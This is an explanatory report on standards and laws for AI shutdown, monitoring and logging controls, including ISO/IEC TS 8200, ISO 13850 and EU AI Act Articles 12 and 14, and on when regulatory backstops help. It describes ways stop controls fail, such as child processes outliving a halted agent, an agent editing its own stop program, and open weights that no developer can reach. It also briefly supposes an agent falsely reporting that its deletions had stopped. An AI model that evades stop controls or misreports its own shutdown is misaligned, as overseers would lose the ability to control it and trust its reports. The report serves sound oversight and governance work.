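# Technical Standards for AI Shutdown and Monitoring Controls, and When Regulation Helps Their Adoption

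## What technical standards are and how law gives them force

A technical standard is a document, agreed in a standards body, that sets requirements or guidance for a product, process or organisation. Standards bodies are now writing standards for artificial intelligence, including some that cover how people stop an AI system, how they monitor it, and what records it keeps of its own operation. Most of these standards are binding only if a law, a contract or a court gives them force.

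An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a series of actions towards a goal, such as running code or using other software. Suppose an agent starts deleting customer records that it should have left alone, and an employee presses stop. The agent might halt at once and leave a database half changed, or it might finish the current batch first. The button might also halt one copy of the agent while three others keep running. If no standard or law applies, the company that built the agent has decided what the button does, possibly without anyone writing the decision down. A standard puts that decision in a published document that competitors, customers and governments have had a chance to dispute.

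### The bodies that write standards

Two organisations run the main international programme. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a non-governmental body whose members are 170 national standards bodies, according to ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025). The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) does similar work for electrical and electronic goods. SC 42, a subcommittee of their joint committee on information technology (JTC 1), has handled AI since 2018. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) reported that by September 2025 SC 42 had 49 participating national bodies, 26 observing ones, more than 800 experts, 40 published documents and 61 projects under way.

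Countries vote in SC 42, and companies take part through experts nominated by their national bodies. Outside organisations can also join as liaisons, which lets them read drafts. Liaisons in the closest category can also propose new projects. ISO lists the European Commission, the OECD and the engineering association IEEE in that category.

Europe's own standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, set up a joint AI committee called JTC 21 in June 2021. Its most important products are harmonised standards, which are European standards written at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. For the EU's AI Act, the Commission has requested standards in ten areas, including logging and human oversight. Commission officials observe the committee's meetings but do not draft the standards.

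Unlike ISO, IEEE lets companies participate in working groups under their own names. The *Standards Board Bylaws* of IEEE SA, the association's standards arm, allow participants to be either individuals or entities.

Unlike ISO and IEEE, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is part of a government, but this doesn't give its documents more legal weight. In its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), launched that February, the agency promises "voluntary guidelines to inform industry-led standardization". Its best-known AI document, the AI Risk Management Framework, is also voluntary. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) lists NIST alongside ISO and IEEE as a standards organisation. This usage is common but a little loose, because no assembly of national bodies votes on a NIST framework.

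### How a committee reaches consensus

The joint procedures of ISO/IEC (2026) set out how a proposal becomes a standard. Two-thirds of the participating members that vote must approve the proposal, and in a committee the size of SC 42 at least five of them must commit experts to the project. Those experts write a working draft. The national bodies then have at least eight weeks to comment on a committee draft, and the committee must answer every comment. Once the chair judges that consensus exists, all national bodies have 12 weeks to vote. The draft passes if two-thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If the text then changes in substance, a six-week vote on a final draft usually follows. A project that has not reached this last stage after 36 months lapses automatically, although the organisations can grant one extension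 of up to a year.

"Consensus" here means general agreement with no "sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important part of the interests concerned. It need not be unanimous. The committee's leaders decide whether an objection counts as sustained. Objectors get a hearing and can appeal, but they have no veto. IEEE (2023) requires at least 75% approval in the ballot, and the working group must still consider negative votes that come with comments.

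These rules affect the content of a shutdown standard. A few developers who dislike a strict stop requirement cannot block it, but they have many chances to argue for milder wording, and the easiest concession for a committee to make is to change one verb.

### "Shall", "should" and the kinds of document

The drafting rules of ISO/IEC (2021) give each modal verb a fixed meaning. "Shall" marks a requirement, and a company that departs from it cannot claim conformance. "Should" marks a recommendation, so a company can ignore every "should" in a standard and still claim conformance. "May" gives permission. Drafters use "must" only for constraints from outside the standard, such as laws of nature or the law of a particular country, and not for the standard's own requirements.

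In a standard, "the system shall halt within two seconds of a stop command" is a requirement. Replacing "shall" with "should" makes it a recommendation, a difference that a hurried reader could miss.

Two further drafting rules matter for shutdown. The first is that a requirement must be objectively verifiable. The rules give "sufficiently strong" as an example of wording that fails, and "The system shall stop promptly" would fail too. The second is that a requirement should preferably specify performance rather than design. In the rules' example, a standard for a table specifies how much load and pushing it must withstand and leaves the number of legs to the maker. A shutdown standard would likewise specify what state the system must reach and how fast, and would leave most decisions about the controls, such as whether to use a red button, to the maker.

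The type of document limits which verbs can appear in it.

| Document | What it can contain | When a committee uses it |
|---|---|---|
| International Standard | Requirements, recommendations or both | The members agree on the subject |
| Technical Specification | Requirements, recommendations or both | The subject is still developing, or agreement on a full standard is out of reach for now |
| Guidance | Recommendations, no requirements | The members want to advise on good practice; a full International Standard can take this form |
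| Technical Report | Information only | The members want to publish a survey or describe the state of the art |

A Technical Specification can be published faster because it needs only a two-thirds majority in a single eight-week ballot. ISO describes it as a document that is published for immediate use and feedback and may later become a full standard. IEEE has similar categories. IEEE SA's *Standards Board Operations Manual* distinguishes standards, which contain mandatory requirements, from recommended practices and from guides, which suggest alternatives without a clear recommendation.

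A subject often moves from one type of document to the next. Functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a control system working correctly, is a current example. SC 42 and an IEC committee have published a Technical Report on functional safety and AI, and are following it with a series of Technical Specifications numbered 22440. The 2025 plan of ISO/IEC JTC 1 allowed up to three years to publish the series, with possible conversion to a full International Standard after that.

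Some International Standards, such as ISO/IEC 23894 on managing AI risk, contain guidance rather than requirements. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, warns that documents containing only guidance and recommendations cannot give a product the legal benefits of a harmonised standard. A committee that changes "shall" to "should" to win agreement may therefore remove what would have made its document legally useful.

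### From voluntary text to obligation

A standard does not by itself oblige anyone to follow it. ISO/IEC say so in their drafting rules, and the European Union (2024) legally defines a standard as a technical specification "with which compliance is not compulsory". (The EU uses "technical specification" here more broadly than ISO, which has a document type of the same name.) The obligation has to come from somewhere else, and there are six main routes.

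Contracts are the most ordinary way to give a standard legal force. A bank that buys an AI agent can require the supplier to conform to ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, and a supplier that doesn't conform is then in breach of contract. Governments can require the same when they buy. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012) has an article on the use of technical specifications for information technology in public procurement.

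Negligence law applies after someone has been harmed. That person argues that a company failed to take reasonable care, and cites a published standard as evidence of what a careful company does. The company whose agent deleted the customer records might have to explain why it ignored a well-known recommendation on stopping. Miesner and Mattiuzzo (2015), in a German newsletter on occupational safety, cautioned standards committees that judges and contract partners may treat even non-binding content as something a company knew and should have followed. Although a "should" is weaker than a "shall", ignoring it can therefore still have legal consequences.

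A safe harbour reduces or removes liability for companies that follow a named standard. Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018, for example, gives a business a defence to certain lawsuits after a data breach if its security programme reasonably conforms to a listed framework, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework.

The EU gives technical standards legal force through a presumption of conformity. If a product meets a harmonised standard cited in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The European Commission describes this as shifting the burden of proof to public authorities, which have to show that the product does not comply. Once the unfinished European AI standards are in place, a company selling a high-risk AI system could rely on a logging standard to show that it meets the AI Act's logging duty. A company may use another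 method instead of the standard, but it must still meet the logging duty and prove that its method is good enough.

A legislature can also cite a standard in a statute and make it compulsory. In the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008, the US Congress did this to ASTM F963, a toy safety standard that had been voluntary.

Last, a law can impose a direct mandate, which states the duty in the law itself and may use a standard to fill in the detail. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would mandate shutdown capability in this way.

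Law also relies on standards. Agarwal and Nene observe that statutes tend to require a property, such as fairness, without naming the methods or benchmarks for assessing it. A bare legal duty to be "able to stop" an AI agent would have the same defect. The company with the runaway agent might have met that duty, because it had a stop button.

### What counts as a regulatory backstop

A regulatory backstop is a legal duty or penalty, or a credible threat of one, that takes effect only if voluntary adoption falls short.

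A government could take four approaches to a shutdown standard. With a mandate, it would legally require every large AI developer to meet the standard from a set date, such as next January, whatever voluntary practice has achieved. With a backstop, it would announce that the legal duty will begin if voluntary adoption falls short, for example in 2029 if fewer than nine in ten large developers meet the standard by the end of 2028. With government guidance, of the kind NIST issues, it would publish advice on how to build a good stop function and attach no consequence to ignoring it. With pure self-regulation, it would do nothing and leave developers to write and police their own rules.

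By this definition the AI Act is mostly a mandate. Its high-risk requirements apply regardless of how many companies comply voluntarily, even though the accompanying standards are optional. People do call such laws backstops in conversation, but this looser usage obscures the fact that a company can avoid a backstop, though not a mandate, by acting early.

Two cases test the definition. In the first, a minister warns that legislation will follow in two years unless developers adopt the standard. They adopt it, and no bill appears. This was still a backstop, because the condition for legislating was never met. In the second, the minister gives the same warning, but the developers do nothing, and neither does the minister when the two years run out. The threat was empty, or became so, and only guidance remains. Before the deadline, an observer could hardly tell the two cases apart. Even when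 all the developers adopt the standard, it is hard to know whether they would have done so anyway. The threat's credibility has to rest on things that are visible beforehand, such as a regulator that already holds the necessary powers, a fixed date, or a published measure of what counts as falling short.

In the other case, a statute requires companies to keep logs of what their AI agents do, but no agency inspects the logs or fines anyone. Because the duty is unconditional, it is a weak mandate rather than a backstop. It may still have some effect, since some companies obey the law as a matter of policy and a court hearing a negligence claim might count missing logs against the defendant. A conditional duty can be just as weak if it comes into force after a shortfall but nobody enforces it. "Takes effect" therefore has to mean that a company still lacking the control faces a real prospect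 of a fine, an order, a lawsuit or the loss of a market.

### The argument for legal pressure

The case for putting law behind shutdown and monitoring standards rests on four premises:

1. A standard can specify the control precisely enough for an engineer to build it.
2. Someone can check whether a company complies.
3. Companies adopt too little of the control when left alone.
4. Legal pressure raises real adoption, at an acceptable cost.

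The argument needs all four premises. If nobody can specify the control, the law enforces vague words. If nobody can check it, companies can get certified without doing the engineering. If companies already install these controls because customers demand them or because an uncontrollable agent is bad for business, regulation adds mostly paperwork. The last premise includes the word "real" because pressure might raise only reported adoption, with companies documenting a stop function that nobody has ever tried on a running system.

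Specification and checking are listed separately but are closely related. Under the ISO/IEC drafting rules, a standard should contain only requirements that can be verified, so when checking fails, the cause is often a badly specified requirement that the committee should not have approved.

Even if all four premises hold, they support a mandate as much as a backstop. Preferring a backstop requires the further claim that a conditional threat achieves much of the same adoption at lower cost or gives the standard time to mature. Timing may be the stronger reason, because a mandate that relies on a standard needs a finished text on the day it comes into force, while a conditional duty can take effect once the text is ready.

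## How standards define a shutdown control

Engineers have had decades to work out what stop buttons on factory machines should do. Their standards specify details that most AI documents leave open, such as whether the power goes off at once and what must happen before the machine may restart. The newer AI standards use much of the same vocabulary but define less clearly what it means for software.

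### Stopping a machine

According to the equipment maker Schneider Electric, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines (IEC 60204-1) sorts stops into three categories by how they handle power to a machine's actuators. Actuators are the parts that produce motion, such as motors and hydraulic cylinders.

- A category 0 stop removes the power immediately, and the machine comes to rest however it can.
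- A category 1 stop keeps the power on while the machine slows down under control, then removes it.
- A category 2 stop also slows the machine under control, but leaves the power on afterwards.

Universal Robots' manual page *Stop Categories* adds that the company's robots keep to their planned path during a category 2 stop. American engineers use the same three categories, which Control Design's trade article *how machines stop in emergency situations* lists as they appear in NFPA 79, the US standard for industrial machinery.

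IEC 60204-1 leaves the choice of stop category to a risk assessment of the particular machine, because cutting the power at once is not always the safest way to stop. It may be safest for a light conveyor belt, but a heavy roller without power might spin for a minute, when its own motor could have braked it in a few seconds.

ISO's *Emergency stop function* (2015), numbered ISO 13850, allows only categories 0 and 1 for emergency stops, so an emergency stop always ends with the power off. A single human action must be enough to trigger it. It must work at all times and override every other function, but it may not impair protective functions such as fire suppression. Once triggered, the stop blocks every start command until someone resets it by hand. The reset permits a restart but must not cause one.

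Two of the standard's requirements are less obvious. The stop must not create new hazards, so some equipment may have to keep running, such as a magnet that holds a piece of metal in place. The designer must also ensure that a person can decide to press the button without first considering what the stop will do. Someone who sees a colleague's sleeve caught in a machine has no time to think about deceleration rates, so the designer must do so in advance.

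ISO treats the emergency stop as an addition to other safeguards and forbids using it to replace them. The EU's Machinery Regulation has the same rule and calls the emergency stop a "backup". The rule exists because an emergency stop does nothing until a person notices the danger, reaches the button and presses it, whereas a guard over a blade is already working by then. Similarly, an AI agent that issues several commands a second could delete many customer records before somebody presses a stop button. A permission setting that blocks deletions would protect those records from the start.

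The machinery regulation also requires the stop controls of linked machines to be able to halt all related equipment whose continued operation could be dangerous. In ISO 13850, a stop button's "span of control" is the part of the machinery it stops, which must normally be the whole machine. Where a factory has several spans, each must be clearly identifiable. The company in the earlier example had a span-of-control problem, because its stop button halted one copy of an agent while three others kept running.

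### What makes a state safe

A stopped machine can still be dangerous, for instance if it is holding a heavy load in the air. Functional safety therefore uses the concept of a safe state. The main standard is the IEC 61508 series, and ISO/IEC's *Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a Technical Report, applies its definitions to AI. A safety function is one that achieves or maintains a safe state of the equipment "in respect of a specific hazardous event".

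Those last words make safety relative to a hazard. A stopped train is usually in a safe state, but if a train is on fire in a tunnel, it may be safer for the driver to keep going until the passengers can get out. A standard therefore can't specify one safe state for all trains, let alone for all AI systems.

IEC 61508 also defines harm fairly narrowly, as physical injury, damage to people's health, and damage to property or the environment. An agent that leaks medical files or pays the wrong supplier causes losses that don't fit this definition well. SC 42 has since published a broader definition of a safe state.

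### Controllability in TS 8200

That definition is in ISO/IEC TS 8200, *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), the nearest equivalent of ISO 13850 for AI. This Technical Specification has a clause of requirements, although its introduction describes the document as mainly guidance.

Controllability means that a controller can intervene in how the AI system functions. TS 8200 gives two conditions for achieving it:

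1. The system can show its state to the controller well enough for the controller to control it.
2. The system can accept and execute the controller's instructions, and its state changes as a result.

A company can easily meet one condition without the other. An employee might see on a dashboard that an agent is deleting records but have no way to intervene. Another might have a working stop button but no way to see that the agent has started three copies of itself.

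TS 8200 deliberately allows the controller to be either an authorised human or "another external agent". A monitoring program that stops an AI agent when the agent accesses prohibited files would count as a controller. This makes sense for systems that act faster than people can react, but it also means that a system can be controllable in the ISO/IEC sense even if no person is monitoring it.

Controllers act through control points, the parts of the system's interface where they can apply a control. A control point can be a physical switch, a software function or a component that receives signals. For a typical agent, the control points might include a command that ends its process, a setting that pauses its queue of tasks, and the account page where an administrator can cancel its passwords. TS 8200 uses "span of control" to mean the set of control points available for a given purpose, whereas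 ISO 13850 uses it to mean the machinery that a button stops, so an engineer and an AI developer could misunderstand each other when they use the phrase.

In a transfer of control, one controller releases control points and another takes them over. The handover need not change what the system is doing. Suppose an engineer going off shift gives up access to the stop command before the night engineer has logged in. Nobody can stop the agent until the night engineer logs in, even though its stop function works. TS 8200 has separate clauses on uncertainty during a transfer and on the cost of the transfer.

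Control also has a cost, which ISO/IEC define as the resources spent plus any external effects. Stopping a hospital's scheduling agent might take one second of an administrator's time and cause six hours of muddled appointments. Counting those hours helps when comparing two ways of stopping the agent. It can also give a company a defensible reason to delay a shutdown, so a designer following ISO 13850 would want the calculation finished long before an emergency.

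#### Safe, unsafe and out of control

TS 8200 defines a safe state as one that "does not have or lead to unwanted consequences or loss of control". Every other state is unsafe, including any uncertain state. So if nobody can tell whether a halted agent has left the accounts in order, the system counts as unsafe until someone confirms that it has. This default is sensible and easy to write into a standard.

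Stability is separate from safety. A system is stable when its parameters and observable characteristics stay the same, within some tolerance, for a specified period. A frozen system can therefore be stable but unsafe, like the machine holding its load in the air.

The worst case is the "out of control state", an unsafe state in which the system "cannot listen for or execute feasible control instructions". ISO/IEC list communication failures, resource shortages and security problems among the causes. The obvious remedy for a communication failure is to make the system halt when it stops receiving a regular signal. EU machinery law (EUR-Lex) already applies this idea to self-propelled rail machinery used in underground work, which must have a device that stops the vehicle if the driver is no longer in control. An agent built this way would need continuing permission to run, so a broken connection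 would stop it. The drawback is that a network fault could interrupt it in the middle of delicate work.

The definition of a safe state leaves open who decides which consequences are "unwanted". A retailer may regard a lost hour of sales as unwanted, while its customers care more about their card details. TS 8200 calls for designers to identify a system's states during design and development and sort them into safe and unsafe. It recommends that each state be meaningful to the business, last long enough for tests, be observable through means such as logs, and be reachable through a defined set of operations. Following this advice gives engineers specific states to build and inspectors specific states to check. Without such a list, "the system shall enter a safe state" would fail the ISO/IEC drafting rule that requirements must be verifiable.

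#### A separate system does the controlling

ISO/IEC treat a controllable AI system as two connected systems, one that performs the AI functions and another, external to the AI, that controls it.

Under the TS 8200 view, controllability has to come from something outside the model, such as software that can end the agent's process whatever text the model produces. Training a language model to stop when told to, or writing that instruction into its prompt, does not meet this requirement. The model will usually comply, but the shutdown then depends on the same component that has to be stopped.

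The Technical Report on functional safety sorts uses of AI in safety-related systems by level, which gives a way to describe how separate an agent and its stop control are. Level D applies where the AI is not part of the safety function and is segregated well enough that it cannot affect that function. The report's example is a "sandbox", a closed-off environment in which software can run without reaching anything else. A stop control for an agent should be designed to reach level D. Many agents would fall short in practice, because an agent with administrator rights on a server can usually edit the stop program installed on the same server.

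### The stop button in EU law

The EU AI Act's *Article 14 Human Oversight* requires providers to supply a high-risk AI system in a form that lets the people assigned to oversee it intervene in its operation or interrupt it. They must be able to do this through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that lets the system "come to a halt in a safe state". The duty applies "as appropriate and proportionate", and the measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build these measures into the system, where technically feasible, or specify them for the deployer to carry out.

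The Act is stricter than TS 8200 in requiring overseers to be natural persons, but looser about what counts as a shutdown control. A "similar procedure" might be a button on a screen or a page in a manual telling staff whom to call. In a non-binding guide, Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), reads the provision as calling for "a mechanism for deactivating the system and/or an associated procedure". For ways to comply, the guide points to its section on governance with a "human in/on the loop". Even if the "or" appears to allow a procedure alone, the system still needs a control point through which staff can halt it. TS 8200 describes controllability as a technical prerequisite of human oversight.

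The Act does not define "safe state", and harmonised standards are meant to fill this kind of gap. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the German standards institute DIN, lists the contents of prEN 18229-3, CEN and CENELEC's draft on human oversight. The draft has functional requirements for four kinds of intervention by a designated person: disregard, override, reverse and safe state transition. The first three names come from the Act's rule that overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse a system's output, and the fourth corresponds to the stop button.

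In ordinary usage, disregarding, overriding and reversing an AI system's output are different actions, and none of them stops the system. Suppose a bank's loan system recommends rejecting an applicant. A loan officer disregards the output by making a decision without using it, and overrides it by approving the loan despite the recommendation. The officer reverses the output by undoing a rejection that has already taken effect, perhaps by withdrawing the letter and correcting the applicant's file. In all three cases, the system goes on to the next applicant. A safe state transition would halt the system itself, ideally with no application left half processed.

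An output is harder to reverse when it is an action, such as an agent sending money abroad or deleting files that have no backup, than when it is a letter a bank can withdraw. People also need time to intervene, and the draft has clauses on the "reaction timeframe" and on cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a summary by the British standards body BSI, says the draft contains requirements as well as guidance. The draft therefore avoids the problem that the Joint Research Centre warned of in documents that contain only guidance.

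### Guidance, fail-safe design and NIST

SC 42 has its own project on the subject, ISO/IEC 42105, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025). It was a draft International Standard in November 2025 and was still unpublished when the public comment period in Germany ended on 16 February 2026. It may well improve how companies arrange oversight, but because it is guidance, lawmakers who need a testable stop requirement will have to find one elsewhere.

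IEEE 7009, published in 2024, concerns the fail-safe design of autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. A fail-safe design brings a system to an acceptable condition when something goes wrong, whether or not anyone has pressed a button. The standard's scope includes methods for measuring how well a system fails safely, on a scale from weak to strong. A scale is more suitable than checking whether a button exists, because two products with identical buttons can differ greatly in the problems they leave after a shutdown.

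Under MANAGE 2.4 of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, organisations should have mechanisms for superseding, disengaging or deactivating an AI system whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with its intended use, and should assign responsibility for using them. Assigning responsibility matters because a stop button is of little use if every employee assumes somebody else will press it. The item describes an outcome for the organisation but does not specify the engineering, including the state in which a deactivated system should end up. NIST has promised further voluntary guidelines as part of its 2026 initiative on AI agents, and these could supply some of that detail.

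### Six things that "shut it down" can mean

People agree on what a machine's power switch disconnects, but an AI agent has no single equivalent. It consists of a model, which is a large file of numbers called weights, and software that runs the model to produce output (a process called inference) and carries out the model's instructions. The agent also uses accounts on other systems and may start programs that keep running without it. "Shut it down" could therefore mean any of the following.

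| Action | What it ends | What can carry on | Who can usually do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop one action | A single command or use of a tool | The agent, which may try again another way | The user or deployer |
| End a session | The agent's current run | Programs it started, scheduled jobs, other sessions | The user or deployer |
| Revoke access | The agent's ability to log in to other systems | The agent itself, and work those systems have already accepted | The owner of the accounts |
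| Halt inference | All output from the model on particular computers | Programs the agent started, copies of the model elsewhere | Whoever runs the computers |
| Withdraw a model | The provider's offer of the model to customers | Copies outside the provider's control | The provider |
| Delete weights | One stored copy of the model | Every other copy, and all effects of past actions | Whoever holds that copy |

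The actions in the table can't be ranked simply from mild to severe. Revoking an agent's access to a payment system may prevent more harm than deleting its weights, because a program the agent started can keep making payments without the model but not without a valid login. Withdrawing a model affects every customer who relies on it, including those whose agents were behaving well. Deleting weights is rarely the right response to an emergency, and it destroys evidence that investigators might need. If no other copy exists, it is also the only action in the table that nobody can undo.

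A standard or law that requires "shutdown capability" therefore has to name the action it means. Article 14 covers interrupting a system in use, which is closest to ending sessions or halting inference. MANAGE 2.4 is broad enough to cover most of the actions in the table. TS 8200 can describe any of them if someone has identified the relevant states and control points.

### Halfway through a database migration

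Suppose a retailer asks an agent to move 10 million customer orders from an old database to a new one. The agent divides the orders into 1,000 batches and starts three child processes, which are programs that can run by themselves once launched. The first copies each batch to the new database. The second deletes the batch from the old database after it has been copied. The third emails the customers that their order history has moved. The agent holds an administrator's password for both databases and a cloud access token that is valid for another 50 minutes.

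After 600 batches, an employee notices that the copied orders have no delivery addresses, and presses stop.

If the button only halts inference, it is like a stop control that cuts power to a machine's controller but not to its moving parts. The model produces no more text and the agent appears to have stopped, but the three child processes keep running without the model. At one batch every two seconds, they would finish the other 400 batches in a little over 13 minutes and strip the addresses from 4 million more orders.

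A better button would kill the agent and all its children at the same instant. This is equivalent to a category 0 stop and immediately prevents further damage. The batch in progress probably survives, because databases group related operations into transactions. TS 8200 includes the standard definition of these, and their relevant property is atomicity, which means that either the whole transaction takes effect or none of it does. A half-copied batch therefore disappears from the new database and remains in the old one.

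The migration as a whole is not atomic, though. Six million orders are now in the new database without addresses, and 4 million are still in the old one. If the website still reads the old database, most customers will find their orders missing. A warehouse that reads the new one has no addresses to send parcels to. The situation is stable because nothing is changing any more, but it is plainly unsafe in the TS 8200 sense.

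Revoking the agent's credentials can also leave some of its access in place. Many databases check a password only when a program connects, so changing it leaves existing connections working. Some access tokens stay valid until they expire, even if the account is disabled. An administrator also has to close the open connections and may have to block the tokens at each service that accepts them.

The equivalent of a category 1 stop takes more steps:

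1. Stop the deletions and the emails, because nobody can easily undo them.
2. Let the current copying transaction finish, or cancel it.
3. Switch the website and the warehouse to a holding mode, so that neither acts on incomplete orders.
4. Record which batches have moved and which emails have gone out.
5. Close the connections, cancel the password and the token, and end all four processes.
6. Block any automatic restart until a person resets the system.

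The last step, keeping the system stopped, is easy to forget. Companies often run software under a supervising program that restarts it after a crash, and that program may treat an emergency stop as a crash. ISO 13850 addresses this problem for machines by requiring an emergency stop to stay in effect until someone resets it by hand.

#### What counts as stopped

The documents give different verdicts on the abrupt kill. It would probably satisfy MANAGE 2.4, provided that the retailer had made somebody responsible for it, since the agent was producing the wrong outcome and somebody deactivated it. Article 14 would be harder to satisfy, because the system has halted but not in a safe state. (A retailer's migration agent is unlikely to count as high-risk under the EU AI Act, so the article serves here only as a test. An agent that moved records of welfare claims as part of deciding them might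 well be covered.)

Read literally, TS 8200 classes the system as out of control after the kill, even though every process has stopped, because the orders are in an unsafe state and the stopped agent cannot execute instructions. Counting the controlling part as part of the system, as ISO/IEC do, resolves this. If that part is still running and can put the website into its holding mode, the system can still respond to instructions, so it is unsafe but not out of control. If the kill also stopped the controlling part, the retailer really has lost control until an engineer makes repairs by hand.

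Of the four functions in the European draft, the employee needed safe state transition. Disregarding or overriding the agent's plan would have helped before the migration began. Reversing the migration is possible only if the retailer has a backup, and doing so won't recall the emails sent for 6 million orders.

#### Is an abrupt halt safe?

It depends on which does more damage, the work that continues during a slower stop or the mess that a sudden one leaves behind. Let *r* be the harm done per second while the system winds down, *T* the number of seconds this takes, and *C* the extra harm from stopping abruptly. A controlled stop is better when

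*r* × *T* < *C*.

If the retailer's controlled stop took 40 seconds and the deletions continued throughout, 20 more batches, or 200,000 orders, would be lost, and the abrupt kill would seem preferable. Stopping the deletions first brings *r* close to zero, so the remaining steps can take longer.

The formula assumes that the wind-down goes as planned. An agent that has misunderstood its task, or that an attacker has taken over, is a poor choice to run its own shutdown. It might report that the deletions have stopped when they haven't. This is a practical reason for the separation in TS 8200. The controlling part should perform the six steps itself, using its own credentials, which should allow it to pause and restore but do little else. It should also have a time limit, after which it kills everything, even if the steps are unfinished. Ordinary operating systems already offer both a request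 to exit, which gives a program a chance to tidy up, and a forced kill, which the program cannot block.

Under the ISO 13850 principle, the designer works out the shutdown sequence and time limit in advance, so the employee only has to press the button.

The most effective measure is for the agent to plan its work so that the steps nobody can undo come last. Whether an abrupt halt is safe depends largely on this order. If the agent had left the old database untouched until someone had checked the new one, the retailer could have killed every process at any moment and lost only time. A standard could require this ordering too, although the requirement would apply to how agents plan and not to the stop control.

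The example partly supports the first premise of the argument for regulation, that a standard can specify the control precisely enough to build. Much of the specification can be the same for every agent. A standard could require that after a stop command the system starts no new action within one second, that every process it launched ends within 30 seconds, and that nothing restarts without a manual reset. Engineers could build to these requirements, and a committee could debate the numbers. The safe state, however, depends on the databases, the website and the warehouse. The standard can require the developer or deployer to list the safe states and show how the system reaches them, but leave the contents of the list to people who know the business.

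### When the developer has no control point

The controls described so far work only if someone can reach the running system. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can halt inference for one customer or for all of them. But some developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Downloaded copies can run without further contact with the developer, so taking down the download page and withdrawing the licence would not stop them.

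Under TS 8200, the developer holds no control point. The system may still be controllable, because whoever runs the copy can end its processes or unplug the server. It is also not necessarily out of control, because the standard defines that term by whether the system can respond to instructions, not whether a particular company can send them. The developer has in effect made a permanent transfer of control to everyone who downloads the file.

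A developer could build a control point into the download by supplying the weights with software that needs permission from a central server before each run. But weights are only numbers, and a competent user can load them into other software that lacks this check. Machinery manufacturers rarely face this problem. A buyer can remove the emergency stop from a press but has to do it to each press separately, whereas one person who removes the permission check can share the result with everybody.

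For open weights, a shutdown standard can work only when it applies to the system that someone builds and runs. A hospital that builds a triage assistant on downloaded weights can give it a stop control as good as any other, with documented safe states and a named person responsible for it on each shift. Legislators who want the original developer to be able to shut down every copy would have to impose that duty before the weights are published, because no engineering can satisfy it afterwards.

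## How standards define logging, monitoring and human oversight

A stop control does nothing until a person or program decides to use it. In the retailer's migration, the agent had already moved 6 million orders when an employee noticed the missing addresses. Standards bodies are now drafting rules on what an AI system should record, who should watch it, and how quickly that person must be able to act. The main European drafts support the EU AI Act and take much of their vocabulary from it.

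### Four activities that are easy to confuse

The draft standard ISO/IEC 24970, *AI system logging* (2025), defines logging as making a record, and monitoring as "ongoing observation and assessment" of a system by automated tools or people. A company whose logs nobody reads until something has gone wrong can therefore be logging without monitoring. Human oversight goes further than monitoring because the people responsible for it must be able to intervene. Post-market monitoring is a provider's duty to follow its product in use, often across many customers and over several years.

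| Activity | Who does it | When | Main article of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging | Software that the provider builds in | Automatically, as the system runs | 12 |
| Live monitoring | The deployer, often with automated tools | During use | 26(5) |
| Human oversight | People whom the deployer assigns, with measures that the provider built or specified | During use | 14 and 26(2) |
| Post-market monitoring | The provider | For as long as the product is in use | 72 |

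A bank's loan system could involve all four. Software records every recommendation the system makes, which is logging. A dashboard alerts staff when the rejection rate jumps, which is live monitoring. A loan officer who approves an applicant against the system's advice is exercising human oversight. Through post-market monitoring, the provider compares results from 40 banks and finds that the model does badly with self-employed applicants, a problem no single bank had enough cases to detect.

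The European drafts cover logging in prEN 18229-1 and human oversight in prEN 18229-3, and both documents have clauses on monitoring during use. The draft on quality management has a clause on post-market monitoring next to one on reporting serious incidents, according to the contents list in *prEN 18286* from ELOT, the Greek standards body.

A company can do one of these things well and still fail at another. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) notes that keeping a log does not fulfil the oversight duty in Article 14. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) adds that a log may satisfy the recording duty and still be useless for oversight if it lacks the information an overseer needs to make a decision. For example, the retailer's agent might have accurately logged "batch deleted" 600 times, but an employee reading those entries could not tell whether anyone had checked the copies first.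 A requirement from the security organisation OWASP, quoted in *Agentic process evidence*, would help. It calls for audit logs of security-critical actions that an AI system takes on its own initiative, including who approved each action, its parameters and the outcome.

### Article 12 and the two logging drafts

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's post-market monitoring, and let deployers monitor the system's operation. *EU AI Act* (2025), by the German electrical engineering association VDE, links these three purposes to other duties in the Act.

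Article 12 specifies what logs must contain for only one kind of high-risk system, remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for instance from camera images. Those logs must contain the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that produced a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. For every other high-risk system, the article states the purpose of the logs but not which events to record.

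Two draft standards are meant to fill the gap. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes ISO/IEC 24970 as the technical layer and prEN 18229-1 as a European layer that connects it to the Act. Under the Vienna Agreement of 1991, ISO and CEN avoid duplicating work, and the international committee leads where technical experts already agree on the problem. The European draft cites ISO/IEC 24970 as a normative reference, so at least some of the international text becomes part of its requirements. The European draft also includes the annex that maps each clause to the Act, and a presumption of conformity depends on that mapping.

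Both texts were still drafts in mid-2026, and the European one carries a warning that it may change without notice. It has already changed considerably. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), written in April, describes prEN 18229-1 as a single document on logging, transparency and human oversight for all types of AI system, including autonomous ones that work in several steps. By May, the document with that number covered only logging, though CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a companion draft from the same month, still cites the old combined title.

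#### The technical layer: ISO/IEC 24970

ISO/IEC make risk the main basis for deciding what to log. The organisation must consider risk when it chooses which events to detect, which of those count as relevant, and which relevant ones to record. It may also vary the level of detail, for example by logging more often during a cyberattack.

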